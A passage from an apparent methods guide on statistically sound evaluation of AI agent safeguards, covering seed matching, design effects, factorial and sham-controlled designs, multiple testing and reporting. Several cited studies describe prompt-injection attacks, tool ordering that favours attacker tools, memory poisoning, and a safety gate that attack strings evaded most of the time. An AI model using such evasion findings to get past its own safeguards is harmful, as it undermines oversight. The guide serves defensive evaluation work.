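A developer can often get the same precision from fewer runs by using the same seeds in both arms. If seed 17 produces an unusually difficult set of customers, the agent looks worse with and without the filter. Subtracting one result from the other removes this shared difficulty.

The gain depends on the correlation ρ between the two results for a seed. With S matched pairs, the variance of the average difference is

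2 × 10² × (1 − ρ) / S

A correlation of 0.5 between paired runs halves the variance of their difference. Detecting a 5-point effect with 80% power then takes 10² × 2.8² / 5² ≈ 32 pairs, or 64 runs instead of the 126 needed without pairing. The exact calculation gives 34 pairs. The developer must also analyse the results as pairs, since treating them as two separate groups loses this advantage.

Matching works best when the seed fixes something that both arms share, such as the starting position or the order of the tools. It does little for sampling seeds, because once a filter changes the prompt, the same random numbers lead the model to different words, and the correlation between the arms' results may be close to zero.

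Bounite and Iklassov used matching to settle whether the sandwich defence, which repeats the user's task after every tool result, protects Llama-3.1-8B from prompt injection. The defence lowered the rate of successful attacks by 4.5 points at one hash seed and by 1.8 at another. Two undefended runs could differ by 5 points just because of the hash seed, so neither single-seed result was strong evidence that the defence worked.

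Bounite and Iklassov then replaced Python's accidental ordering of the tools with one set by a key. The key is a random number that the evaluator draws and a program uses to shuffle the tools separately for each test case. Under a given key, each case always shows its tools in the same order, whatever the hash seed. The key therefore acts as an environment seed that the evaluator can choose, record and reuse. When they changed the hash seed under a fixed key, none of the 400 results changed for any of their seven agents.

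With the same eight keys in both arms, the defence lowered the attack rate under every key, by 4.6 points on average. These runs extended earlier ones, so Bounite and Iklassov treated the result as exploratory. They fixed the design of a second test before running it with eight new keys. The rate again fell under every key, by 4.8 points on average. If the defence did nothing and each difference were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all eight having the same sign would be 2/2⁸, or 0.8%. Correcting for a second agent in the same test doubles this to 1.6%.

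They had also tried different keys in the two arms, which gave a fall of only 3.2 points. Even without a defence, the attack rate was 1.6 points higher under the defended arm's keys than under the others. Correcting for this chance difference gives a fall of 4.8 points, close to both matched results.

The second test is a replication by the same researchers, who drew the keys at random but did not publish a commitment to them beforehand. It also covers one model, with every response generated at temperature zero. For another model, Qwen3.5-9B, the same test gave a difference of +0.3 points, which Bounite and Iklassov could not distinguish from zero.

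### Counting the same evidence twice

Many experiments produce several results from each seed, or several seeds for each task. Results that share a seed or a task tend to agree, so ten of them carry less information than ten independent results. The design effect measures how much less. It is the true variance of an estimate divided by the variance the researcher would calculate if all the results were independent. For a simple average over groups of k results, with a correlation ρ between results in the same group, it is

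design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × ρ

In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, a preprint on agent memory, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that wrote conclusions into a store of notes and later read them back. A store that began with false notes could clean itself, or the false notes could take it over, which the researchers call capture. They ran five models on each of 44 seeds, giving 220 runs per condition. For levels pooled over the models, such as the overall capture rate, the design effect was about 3.6, so the 220 runs were worth about 61 independent ones. Standard errors calculated as if all 220 runs were independent would have been only about half as large as they should be.

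An early check missed the problem because it used only three seeds, which give too few comparisons to show how much seeds differ. The seed seemed to explain 2% of the variance in that check, but it explained 68.8% with nine seeds. With five models per seed, using these shares as ρ in the formula gives design effects of 1.08 and 3.75. When Chen and colleagues went from three seeds to 44, capture rates in the control condition changed by as much as 68 points. A correlation that had supported one of their claims fell from 0.98 to between 0.31 and 0.80.

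The design effect was only 1.1 to 1.5 for comparisons between two conditions within the same seed, because subtracting one result from the other removes most of the variation that runs under a seed share. So a developer with a few dozen seeds may know quite precisely how much a filter reduces the unsafe rate but have only a rough idea of the rate that remains.

The same study shows that an average over seeds can be misleading. When 90% of the notes were false at the start, runs tended to end near one extreme or the other, and only about 8% ended near the overall average. For a safety outcome like this one, a developer should report how often runs end badly as well as the average.

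*DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026), a preprint, tested how well software agents remember things between sessions. Each of its 60 tasks is designed so that the agent passes only if it recalls something from an earlier session, such as a reviewer's demand for a particular marker in the code. Every memory system attempted every task under three seeds, so each system had 180 results, three from each task.

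Extra seeds help confirm how two systems handle the same traps, but they add no new traps on which to compare the systems, so those 180 results should not be treated as 180 independent pieces of evidence. Suppose system A passes five traps that system B fails, and does so under all three seeds. Counting 15 wins and no losses gives a p-value of 2/2¹⁵, or 0.00006. But if A beats B on these traps whatever the seed, there are only five independent wins, and the p-value is 2/2⁵, or 0.06.

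Singh therefore made the trap the unit of analysis and treated the three seeds as repeated observations. In a follow-up study with a plan fixed in advance, the intervals calculated this way imply design effects of about 2 to 3 for the four systems. With three seeds, the design effect can't be much more than 3, and a value of 3 would mean that the second and third seeds almost always repeated the first. For these systems, 180 results gave about as much information as 60 to 90 independent ones.

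One comparison in the follow-up shows how fragile a result can be with so few effective observations. A commercial memory service set to store text word for word passed 97 of 180, and a simple record of past events passed 82. The trap-level test gave a p-value of 0.03. When Singh reduced each trap to a pass or fail by majority vote over the seeds, the p-value rose to 0.22. Singh had labelled the comparison secondary and claims no advantage for the service.

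*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026), also a preprint, provides a good model for an analysis by seed. It used a simulated game in which teams of language-model agents defended a region from intruders. In one team a commander gave the orders, in another the agents bid for tasks in an auction, and in the third each agent chose for itself. The experiment crossed these three teams with two numbers of intruders and five network conditions, and ran all 30 combinations on the same 30 environment seeds, for a total of 900 episodes.

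For a given number of intruders, a seed fixed the starting positions, the lost messages and which defender sent false reports. Ullah and colleagues drew each of these from its own stream of random numbers to keep them the same for every team, a method called common random numbers. Otherwise, an extra draw in one team's episode would have changed all the later draws.

The researchers chose four main comparisons before seeing any outcomes. One compared the commander team with the auction team under four network conditions and with both numbers of intruders, which gave eight matched pairs of episodes per seed. They combined each seed's eight pairs into a single number rather than treating the pairs as independent. For example, if intruders got through in three of a seed's eight commander episodes and one of its eight auction episodes, that seed's number was (3 − 1)/8 = 0.25. They averaged the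 numbers from all 30 seeds and calculated a 95% interval from their spread.

Intruders got through 17 percentage points more often against the commander team, with an interval from 9 to 24. An analysis that treated all 480 episodes as independent would have given almost the same interval. Matching narrows the interval and grouping episodes by seed widens it, and here the two effects roughly cancelled. Ullah and colleagues could not have known that beforehand, and their method remains sound when the effects don't cancel.

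The paper's smaller experiments, which added birds and civilian drones, used only five seeds, so it reports their counts without intervals. The main result also covers a limited range of situations, since all 30 seeds come from one simplified two-dimensional game. The models sampled their responses at a temperature of 1.0, so the spread between seeds includes some sampling variation. It includes no training variation, because the models stayed the same throughout.

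### When one seed is enough

A single run can show that something is possible. If an agent with both the filter and the critic deletes a customer's database once, the two tools do not always prevent such deletions. A run without an accident proves much less, because even after 20 independent runs without one, the true accident rate could be as high as 14%.

One training seed is enough when the question is about one finished model. An operator about to deploy a particular agent doesn't need to know how other agents trained the same way would behave, but still needs enough sampled responses and situations to measure this one. One training seed isn't enough for a company that retrains its agent every month, because next month's agent will come from a new seed.

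One run per arm can also be enough when the effect is much larger than the usual spread between runs. Kim and colleagues found that replacing the mixture of layer types with a single type raised the loss by 1.68%, about six times the standard deviation of a single run, so almost any pair of runs would have shown the effect. Likewise, Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning made their models substantially more harmful in every case, even though the exact score varied with the seed. But researchers can only call an effect large if the spread has already been measured, and a single run gives no estimate of it.

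Some researchers use one seed because their system is deterministic, so every repetition gives the same result. On the server that Bounite and Iklassov controlled, two runs with the same hash seed agreed on all 400 cases. The result was reproducible, but the rate still depended on the hash seed, which was unrelated to the agent or the attack.

### Errors that more seeds leave in place

Averaging over seeds reduces random error, but not an error that is the same in every run. Suppose the judge in the filter experiment misses one unsafe action in five, with or without the filter. True rates of 40% and 25% would then be measured as 32% and 20%, and the filter's estimated effect would be −12 points instead of −15. With 20 seeds per arm, the 95% interval would extend about 6 points either side of −12 and include the true effect. With 2,000 seeds per arm, it would extend only 0.6 points either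 side and exclude the true effect.

A judge that makes different mistakes in different cells can distort the comparison more than one that makes the same mistakes in every cell. For example, if the critic's comments in the log lead the judge to rate a dangerous action as reasonable, the critic will seem to have prevented an action that still happened. Adding runs won't reveal this problem, but a developer can detect it by having people label a sample of runs from each cell without knowing which tools were on.

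Scoring rules can have the same effect. Agent Security Bench counts a run that fails for technical reasons as a failed attack, and running more seeds repeats this mistake. When Bounite and Iklassov tested a defence that puts markers around the user's task, the software for one model, Mistral-Nemo-12B, rejected between 64 and 71 of the 400 cases. The reported attack success rate was 30.0% with the defence and 30.5% without it, so the defence seemed to make almost no difference. On the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, the rate was 35.6% with the defence and 30.3% without it.

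Sorting the tools alphabetically to fix their order introduced another error of this kind. All the attacker tools in the benchmark have names beginning with a capital letter, and the sort places capitals before lowercase letters, so the attacker's tool always came first. Llama-3.1-8B tended to choose the first tool, and its attack rate was 48% with the sorted list, compared with an average of 38% over twelve keys. The 48% figure is right if attackers can choose where their tools appear, but it is misleading as an estimate for tools in random order.

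Tasks can be unrepresentative in ways that running more seeds won't reveal. In the banking study, most failures involved counting days between dates, and extra seeds would have produced more failures of the same type. *DreamBench-SWE* included six traps meant to test whether a memory system could reject a false lesson or hold back when the evidence was thin. An agent with no memory passed all six under all three seeds. Singh judged that the traps could not measure these abilities and drew no conclusions about them from the results.

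## Choosing factors, control conditions and combinations

Running more seeds also won't show which part of a tool is responsible for its effect. If a developer installs a critic and rewrites the agent's instructions at the same time, comparing the old system with the new one measures the combined effect of both changes. To isolate the critic's effect, the developer needs runs in which only the critic changes.

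### Tools with several parts

Human approval is a common safeguard for AI agents. In the preprint *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) first tested it together with a second safeguard, fixed code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out whole social science studies, from choosing a question to drafting the paper. In one arm, the model wrote its own code for preparing the data and estimating the results, and moved from stage to stage automatically. In the other arm, fixed code handled the data and the estimation, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the finished paper.

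Zhu and colleagues crossed these two arms with four datasets, with 25 runs in each of the eight cells. Expert reviewers found critical failures in 72% of the runs without the safeguards and 16% of the runs with them. Because the dataset was a factor, readers can see that the failure rate fell on all four datasets, by 44 to 72 percentage points.

The main experiment can't separate the effects of human approval and fixed code, because every run had both or neither. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran a component ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. It crossed the two safeguards on two of the datasets, with 20 runs per cell. The table shows the failure rates.

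| | No human approval | Human approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Model-written code** | 70% | 45% |
| **Fixed code** | 35% | 20% |

The main effect is −30 points for fixed code and −20 points for human approval, each with a standard error of about 10. The evidence of an effect is therefore good for fixed code and borderline for human approval.

Removing both safeguards raised failures by 50 points, more than the 15 points from removing approval alone and the 25 from removing fixed code alone combined. Zhu and colleagues suggest on this basis that the safeguards complement each other. But for a developer who starts with neither, adding one safeguard reduces the benefit of adding the other. Approval prevents 25 points of failures without fixed code and only 15 with it. The interaction is +10 points with a standard error of 21, and Zhu and colleagues rightly call it exploratory. Detecting an interaction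 of that size reliably would take about 2,650 runs. At their reported cost of $0.80 to $1.50 per run, the model fees would total only $2,100 to $4,000, but three experts would have to review every study.

The outcome measure also favours human approval. Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if the person refused to approve a flawed study. That makes sense if the aim is to keep bad studies from being published, but it rewards a person for rejecting everything, just as counting refusals as safe rewards a filter for blocking everything. In the main experiment, 35% of the runs with safeguards lacked a credible method for establishing cause and effect, but only 16% counted as failures. At least 19 of those 100 runs therefore had a serious defect that didn't count, presumably because a person had refused approval. If they had counted, the safeguards would have lowered the failure rate by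 at most 37 percentage points instead of 56.

### Sham controls

Besides a judgement, an approval step adds prompts, text and delay, any of which could change what the model does next. Liu and colleagues found that a single sentence about a planner's approval can sharply change a model's compliance. A critic might have a similar effect just by adding "a reviewer has checked this action" to the log.

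Surgeons sometimes test an operation by comparing it with a sham, in which they make the incision but leave out the procedure. A sham safeguard likewise keeps the other steps of the real one but leaves out the part that is supposed to make it effective.

A sham version of a tool controls for the effects of the features it shares with the real one. A sham critic that reads every action and approves them all controls for the extra text and delay. One that blocks actions at random, as often as the real critic does, also controls for the effect of blocking in general. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, 40 of them unsafe, and the real critic blocks 30, including 24 unsafe ones. A sham that blocks 30 at random would stop 12 unsafe actions on average. Half of the critic's apparent benefit would then come from the number of actions it blocks, and half from its choice of which to block.

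In *Factorial Ablation for Causal Isolation of Runtime Alignment Mechanisms in Autonomous AI*, Ludvig (2026) used a sham to test a safety gate, a module that checks an agent's behaviour while it runs. The original 3×2×2 design crossed three types of gate with two settings of a generator that tempts the agent and two states of the agent's ledger. Adding a sham gate as a fourth type made the design 4×2×2, with 16 cells and 11,700 trials. What seems to be an earlier abstract by Ludvig describes only the 3×2×2 design, with 9,100 trials, so Ludvig may have added the sham after seeing the first results.

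If agents with a sham gate give in to temptation as often as agents with no gate, while agents with the real gate resist, simply having a module at that point in the system doesn't explain the protection. Ludvig also compared the learned gate with keyword matching on paraphrased requests that contained no trigger words. Keyword matching caught none and the learned gate caught 88.4%, so the learned gate doesn't depend only on particular words.

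Ludvig's main statistic is a partial eta squared of 0.924 for the gate. Partial eta squared is the variation due to one factor, divided by the sum of that variation and the error:

partial η² = SS(factor) / (SS(factor) + SS(error))

SS stands for sum of squares, the measure of variation in an analysis of variance. With four types of gate, the statistic combines all the differences between them, so showing that the real gate beat the sham requires a direct comparison of the two.

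A high partial eta squared doesn't mean a large benefit in use either, because the statistic depends on the noise in the results. In the filter and critic example, the filter's main effect of −12.5 points gives a value of about 0.3 when single runs have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the developer instead analysed averages of 25 runs, the standard deviation would fall to 2 points and the same effect would give about 0.9.

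The value also depends on which conditions the experimenter chose. Ludvig's experiment included a generator built to tempt the agent, but a deployed agent may rarely meet temptation, or may face attackers much better at getting past the gate. Ludvig reports that automated attack strings evaded the gate 94% of the time, human testers 51% and an adaptive language model 46%. Ludvig presents the measurement method as the contribution and doesn't claim that the gate is robust.

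The study is posted on Zenodo, a repository that doesn't peer-review what it hosts. Ludvig reports two independent replications, but they are part of the same unreviewed work.

### Running half the combinations

Adding shams and separating components increases the number of cells, so experimenters often run only some of the combinations. This is called a fractional factorial design.

Suppose a developer has three safeguards: the filter (A), the critic (B) and a new warning in the agent's instructions (C). The developer codes each one +1 when present and −1 when absent. They run four of the eight combinations, setting C to the product of A and B. The last column uses the unsafe rates from the earlier example and assumes that the warning does nothing.

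| Combination | A | B | C | A × B | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 40% |
| Filter only | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 25% |
| Critic only | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 30% |
| All three | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 20% |

To estimate the main effect of the warning, the developer subtracts the average of the two cells without it from the average of the two cells with it:

(40 + 20)/2 − (25 + 30)/2 = +2.5 points

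The useless warning seems to do harm because the columns for C and A × B are identical. Its estimated effect therefore includes half of the 5-point interaction between the filter and the critic, and running more seeds cannot separate the two. Statisticians call such effects aliased. If the warning really lowered the unsafe rate by 2.5 points in every combination, the estimate would be zero and the developer would probably discard it.

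The same design also aliases the filter's main effect with the critic-warning interaction, and the critic's main effect with the filter-warning interaction. The main experiment by Zhu and colleagues is a simpler case. They ran only the conditions with both safeguards and with neither, so they could not separate the effects of the two.

A half design is acceptable when the developer has good reason to think the interactions are small, or is screening many tools and will test the promising ones again in full. The developer can also resolve the ambiguity by running the other four combinations later. In the example, those four would give an estimate of −2.5 points for the warning's effect, and averaging the two estimates gives the correct answer of zero. Aliasing is less of a problem with more factors. A developer with five safeguards can choose 16 of the 32 combinations so that each main effect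 is aliased only with a four-way interaction, and each two-way interaction only with a three-way one. Three-way and four-way interactions are often small enough to ignore.

The design is risky with three safeguards because safeguards often target the same unsafe actions. If every pair overlaps as the filter and critic do, the half in the table makes all three look less effective than they are, and the other half makes them look more effective. Two developers testing the same tools could reach opposite conclusions just because they ran different halves.

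### A design with 242 of 30,720 combinations

When factors have different numbers of levels, experimenters often let a computer choose the combinations. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, a preprint, did this for systems that search a collection of documents and pass the relevant ones to a language model, which writes an answer. The preprint isn't about safety, but builders of these systems also have to choose among parts that may interact. There were eight stages with two to five options each:

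4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 × 4 × 2 × 4 = 30,720 combinations

Levy and colleagues estimated that testing every combination would cost about $600,000 in model fees, so they planned to run 242, less than 1% of them, chosen with a D-optimal design. In this method, the experimenter writes the planned analysis as a matrix X, with a row for each combination and a column for each quantity to estimate. A larger determinant of XᵀX means less joint uncertainty about the estimates. The computer starts with a random set of 242 rows and swaps in unused combinations whenever a swap raises the determinant, stopping when no single swap does.

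The analysis had 232 parameters: one overall average, 22 for main effects and 209 for two-way interactions. If interactions between three or more stages are negligible, the design can estimate every main effect and every two-way interaction from under 1% of the combinations.

But this design leaves only 242 − 232 = 10 residual degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information for estimating error. If each combination supplies one average score and the estimated standard deviation is 10 points, the true standard deviation could easily be from 7 to 17.5 points. Repeating 20 of the combinations would have increased the number of runs by 8%, raised the degrees of freedom to 30 and narrowed that range to 8–13 points.

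Having so few degrees of freedom also inflates partial eta squared. Levy and colleagues predicted that interactions would explain at least 20% of the variance in faithfulness (how well the documents support the answer) after removing main effects. With one score per combination, random error alone would give a value of about 209/(209 + 10), or 95%, even if no two stages interacted. Random error would therefore meet the 20% threshold, although the planned significance test would allow for the few degrees of freedom.

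The design also could not tolerate many missing runs. Levy and colleagues dropped 63 combinations that used one slow option, after a small test showed no benefit from it, and another 12 failed. That left 167 for measuring search quality, and only 122 had faithfulness scores, too few to estimate 232 parameters. They tried reduced versions of the analysis, in which interactions explained 4% of the variance between individual answers and 43% of the variance between averages, where random error alone would produce about 29%. They report the hypothesis as not confirmed. They had hashed their plan before the runs but had not filed it with an outside registry, so they call it "pre-declared".

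They then took the two stages with the strongest apparent interaction and ran all 5 × 4 = 20 combinations on 43 questions, with three seeds each. A test specified in advance found an interaction (p = 0.007), but its partial eta squared was only 0.033, compared with about 0.20 for the same pair in the first experiment. Part of the drop comes from analysing individual answers instead of averages, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. This sequence still suits safety tools, because a developer can screen many combinations with little work and then fully cross the few factors that seem to interact.

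Levy and colleagues also found that separate tests of each change poorly predicted the performance of a complete system. The three changes that most improved the search results would have raised the quality score by 47% if their gains had added up, but the system with all three improved by only 17%. That system also differed from the baseline in other ways, such as how it divided documents, so overlap between the three changes may not explain the whole shortfall.

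### More cells or more seeds

With a fixed budget, each extra cell leaves fewer seeds for the others. Crossing the filter with the critic therefore makes the simple effects less precise, though every run still helps to estimate the filter's main effect.

The choice is harder when the developer adds models in order to learn about models that the experiment doesn't include. Suppose the filter's true effect varies between models with a standard deviation of 8 points, and single runs have a standard deviation of 10. The developer divides 160 runs equally among M models, with half of each model's runs using the filter. The standard errors are:

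- for the effect on one tested model: √(2.5 × M)
- for the average effect across models of this kind: √(64/M + 2.5)

| Models | Cells | Runs per cell | Standard error, one tested model | Standard error, average across such models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 80 | 1.6 points | 8.2 points |
| 2 | 4 | 40 | 2.2 points | 5.9 points |
| 4 | 8 | 20 | 3.2 points | 4.3 points |
| 8 | 16 | 10 | 4.5 points | 3.2 points |
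| 20 | 40 | 4 | 7.1 points | 2.4 points |

An operator who will use only one model should spend all 160 runs on it. A provider choosing a default for future models would do better with eight models and ten runs per cell, although the results for any one model would be too imprecise to detect a 5-point effect reliably. The table leaves out the work of setting up each model. The developer has to connect it to the safeguards and check that the judge scores its responses correctly, which favours using somewhat fewer models.

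## What goes wrong when results are read cell by cell

Someone who reads a whole factorial table one cell at a time, noting where each tool had a significant effect, can reach false conclusions even if the design was sound and every cell had plenty of seeds. An operator who will run only one configuration still has good reason to look closely at the cell for that configuration.

### Significant in one cell but not in the next

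In the filter and critic example, the critic lowered the rate of unsafe actions by 10 points without the filter and by 5 points with it. Each effect has a standard error of 3.2 points, which gives p-values of 0.002 and 0.11. Someone reading the results cell by cell would conclude that the critic works only without the filter, and a developer who already had the filter might decide not to install the critic.

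That conclusion depends on the interaction of +5 points, which the report hasn't tested. The interaction is only 1.1 standard errors from zero, and its 95% interval runs from −3.8 to +13.8. The critic may work just as well alongside the filter, or it may do nothing there. (Showing that it does nothing useful would take an equivalence test.)

Gelman and Stern (2006) made this point in their title, *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*. It also applies when the p-values aren't close to 0.05. Gelman's blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares a p-value of 0.005, which most researchers consider strong evidence, with one of 0.2, which they usually ignore. The two results are 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. If they come from identical experiments, the difference between them is only about 1.1 times its own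 standard error.

An effect that is the same in two conditions will often be significant in only one of them. Suppose the critic's true effect is −7.5 points both with and without the filter. With 20 runs per cell, each effect has a 66% chance of being significant. The chance that exactly one is significant is 2 × 0.66 × 0.34, or 45%, and in those cases the critic's effect would seem to depend on the filter when it doesn't.

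Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, counted how often researchers compare the significance levels of two effects instead of testing the difference between them. They read 513 articles from five leading journals and found 157 in which the researchers might have been tempted to make this mistake. The researchers tested the difference correctly in 78 of these and made the mistake at least once in the other 79. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues thought the correct test would have supported the claim anyway in about a third of the 79, but that the error might be serious in the rest. They also read 120 articles in cellular and molecular neuroscience and found at least 25 with the mistake and none with the correct test. These figures are for 2009 and 2010 and don't show how common the mistake is in AI safety.

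One version of the mistake is to conclude that a brain area has a special role because it shows a significant effect and its neighbours do not. Researchers who test a tool on several models can easily do the same. In the banking study, the gap between scaffolds was large for one model and undetectable for another, but Huyut avoided the mistake by testing the interaction directly.

### Lucky cells in a large table

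Suppose a developer tests a filter on eight models and six kinds of task, comparing cells with and without it in each of the 48 combinations. If the filter does nothing and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95⁴⁸ ≈ 91%

On average, 2.4 of the 48 comparisons will be significant, half of them in each direction. The chance of at least one significant benefit is 70%, and so is the chance of at least one significant harm. If each comparison has a standard error of 3.2 points, the best of the 48 will show a fall of about 7 points on average, so the developer will nearly always have an apparent benefit to announce.

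A researcher can run many tests without noticing, because the usual software for analysis of variance automatically tests every main effect and interaction. An experiment with four factors therefore involves 15 tests. If none of the factors matters and the tests are roughly independent, the chance of at least one significant result is 54%. In *Hidden multiplicity in exploratory multiway ANOVA*, Cramer, van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues (2015) checked all 819 articles that six leading psychology journals published in 2010. Almost half used an analysis of variance with several factors, and only about 1% of those corrected for the number of tests.

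The few researchers who made a correction first ran an overall test of whether anything in the table had an effect, and looked at individual results only if that test was significant. This gives weak protection, because if the filter works, the overall test will probably be significant, and the researcher will then go through the other 14 tests with no correction.

Holm's correction, which the sample plan uses, limits the chance of even one false positive. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. With three tests, it compares the largest p-value with 0.05, then the next with 0.05 × 2/3, then the smallest with 0.05/3. It stops at the first p-value below its threshold and counts that result, and any with smaller p-values, as significant.

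Cramer and colleagues apply Holm's correction and the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to an invented table with p-values of 0.0195, 0.0288 and 0.0329. Without a correction, all three are significant. Under Holm, none are, because the smallest is above its threshold of 0.0167. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, all three are, because the largest is below 0.05. For researchers unsure which method to use, they recommend reporting the results of every one. That works for an exploratory table, but a registered plan should name one method, or the developer can pick whichever gives the more favorable result.

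The choice of correction should depend on how the results will be used. If the developer will tell customers that the filter works on a particular model, a false positive would mislead them, so Holm's correction is the better choice. If the developer only wants a shortlist of cells to test again, Benjamini–Hochberg will miss fewer real effects. Registering fewer hypotheses also helps. In a three-factor experiment, a researcher who names one main effect and one interaction in advance has two tests to correct for instead of seven.

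### Significant estimates are too large

Correcting for the number of tests doesn't correct the size of the estimates. Suppose a filter truly lowers the unsafe rate by 3 points in one cell, and the comparison has a standard error of 3.2 points. To be significant, the estimate has to be at least 6.2 points, more than twice the true effect. This experiment has a 16% chance of a significant result, and the significant estimates average 7.8 points, or 2.6 times the true effect.

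The exaggeration ratio is the average factor by which statistically significant results overstate the true effect. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) explains that this ratio depends only on the size of the true effect divided by the standard error. In the clinical trials it examines, the median power, or chance of detecting the true effect, was 13%, and at that power the exaggeration ratio is 2.9.

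*Refiltering hypothesis tests to control sign error* (2016) shows that if the power is below 50%, every significant estimate is larger than the true effect. With 20 runs per cell, this applies to any true effect smaller than 6.2 points. Significant estimates can also have the wrong sign. At 6% power, which here means a true effect of about 0.9 points, about a fifth of them do, so a developer could report that a slightly helpful filter does harm.

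The exaggeration comes from paying attention only to the significant results. *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) adds that the exaggeration gets worse as the threshold gets stricter. The simplest correction for multiple tests, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With 48 comparisons, an estimate has to be at least 3.3 standard errors from zero, or 10.4 points. If the true effect is 3 points, an estimate can pass only if it is at least about 3.5 times the true effect. The correction removes most false positives, but it makes the estimates that pass less accurate.

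Pass marks for individual cells cause the same problem. The preprint *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a small benchmark that tests whether models can tell an instruction from, for example, a quotation of one. An earlier plan for a follow-up study set a pass mark for each cell. At least three of the four sets of test items had to show an effect whose 95% interval lay wholly above 0.20. Reynolds withdrew the rule before collecting any data because the estimates that passed would be inflated on average.

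Suppose such a rule passes a filter cell only if the whole 95% interval shows a fall of at least 5 points. With a standard error of 3.2 points, the estimated fall must be at least 5 + 6.2 = 11.2 points. A filter with a true effect of 8 points will pass only 16% of the time, and when it does, the report will overstate the effect by at least 40%. Reynolds kept the 0.20 as the smallest effect worth acting on and uses it to decide how many items and repeats the study needs.

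The sample plan's decision rule also selects large estimates, but with 64 runs per cell this inflates the effect much less. If the true effect is 5 points, the significant estimates average about 5.6.

### Points, ratios and odds

Suppose a filter lowers the unsafe rate from 40% to 20% on one model and from 10% to 5% on another. Whether it works better on the first model depends on how the effect is measured. The table compares four common measures. The odds are the unsafe rate divided by the safe rate.

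| Measure | 40% to 20% | 10% to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Change in unsafe rate | −20 points | −5 points |
| Ratio of unsafe rates | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ratio of safe rates | 1.33 | 1.06 |
| Ratio of odds | 0.38 | 0.47 |

There is an interaction of 15 percentage points when the filter's effect is measured as a difference in rates. There is no interaction when the effect is measured as a ratio of unsafe rates, but there is one when the same data are used to compare ratios of safe rates. Measured by odds, the filter works slightly better on the first model.

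The choice of scale can even reverse the ranking. If the filter cut the first model's rate from 40% to 24% and the second model's from 10% to 4%, it would do better on the first model in percentage points (a drop of 16 against 6) and on the second in ratios (0.4 of the original rate remaining against 0.6). A developer who hasn't named the scale in the plan can truthfully claim that the tool works better on either model.

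Percentage points are usually the right scale for an operator because they convert easily into numbers of incidents. Over 1,000 tasks, the filter in the table prevents 200 unsafe actions on one model and 50 on the other. Ratios may be better for predicting how well the filter will work on a new model, if there is reason to think it catches a fixed share of dangerous messages. It makes sense to register one scale for the test and report the other as well.

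Changing the scale can't remove an interaction in which the effect changes sign. If a tool lowers the unsafe rate on one model and raises it on another, it does so whether the effect is measured in percentage points, ratios or odds. A well-supported reversal is therefore stronger evidence that the models differ than a difference in the size of the effect.

### Floors, ceilings and missing cells

Rates near 0% or 100% leave little room for a tool to show an effect. If the filter halves the odds of an unsafe action on every model, a model that starts at 40% falls to 25%, a drop of 15 points, but a model that starts at 3% falls only to 1.5%. Someone reading the table cell by cell could conclude that the filter works on models with high rates of unsafe actions and does nothing for those with low rates. If the tasks are independent, detecting the 15-point drop with 80% power takes about 150 tasks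 per arm, and detecting the 1.5-point drop takes more than 1,500.

A ceiling can hide harm in the same way. If attacks on an agent already succeed 98% of the time, a tool that makes the agent easier to attack can raise the rate by at most 2 percentage points.

When a cell has no unsafe actions, the usual standard error understates the uncertainty. For a rate p measured on n independent tasks, the formula is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives zero when p is zero, as though the developer knew the rate exactly. After 100 tasks with no unsafe action, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

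Missing cells can distort the averages. Suppose model A's unsafe rate is 40% without the filter and 25% with it, and model B's is 10% without the filter. Every run that combines model B with the filter crashes. The average without the filter is (40 + 10)/2 = 25%, and the average with it, from model A alone, is also 25%. The filter appears to have no effect, although it lowered model A's rate by 15 points. The developer should mark the missing cell as empty and limit any claim about the filter to model A.

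Cells in which only some runs fail are harder to spot. Long conversations may crash more often than short ones and also give the agent more chances to do something unsafe. If so, the runs that finish will make the cell look safer than it is. Readers can check for this only if the report lists how many runs the developer started, finished and scored in each cell.

### Repeating only the cells that failed

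A developer who sees a disappointing cell will naturally suspect an error and run it again. Repeating a crashed run can be reasonable under a rule fixed in advance, but repeating a cell because of its result is a different matter. Reynolds warns that "selectively repeating only failing cells would change the estimand".

Suppose a developer tests a useless filter, and each comparison has a standard error of 3.2 points. The developer keeps the result if the measured unsafe rate falls, but otherwise reruns the comparison once and reports the new result instead. Three-quarters of the reported results will show a fall, and the average of all reported results will be −1.3 points. If the developer does this in all 48 comparisons and averages them, the standard error will appear to be about 0.5 points, and the useless filter will appear to have a statistically significant benefit about four times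 out of five.

The average now includes the effect of a second chance after every bad result, which no customer will get, so it no longer estimates what the filter alone does. Combining the old and new runs in the repeated cells only halves the bias. To avoid it, the developer can either repeat every cell or keep the original table unchanged and report the repeated runs separately.

### A reporting procedure

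These errors suggest an order for reporting a factorial comparison:

1. Give the primary contrast first, on the registered scale and with its interval, whatever the result.
2. Before saying that a tool works better in one cell than in another, give the interaction with its interval and the result of the test.
3. Show every cell, with its rate, its interval, the number and kind of seeds, and any failed runs.
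4. Wherever readers will compare several effects, widen the intervals to allow for the number of effects.
5. Give partially pooled estimates next to the raw ones.
6. Label each reading that was not in the plan as exploratory, in the sentence or table row where it appears.

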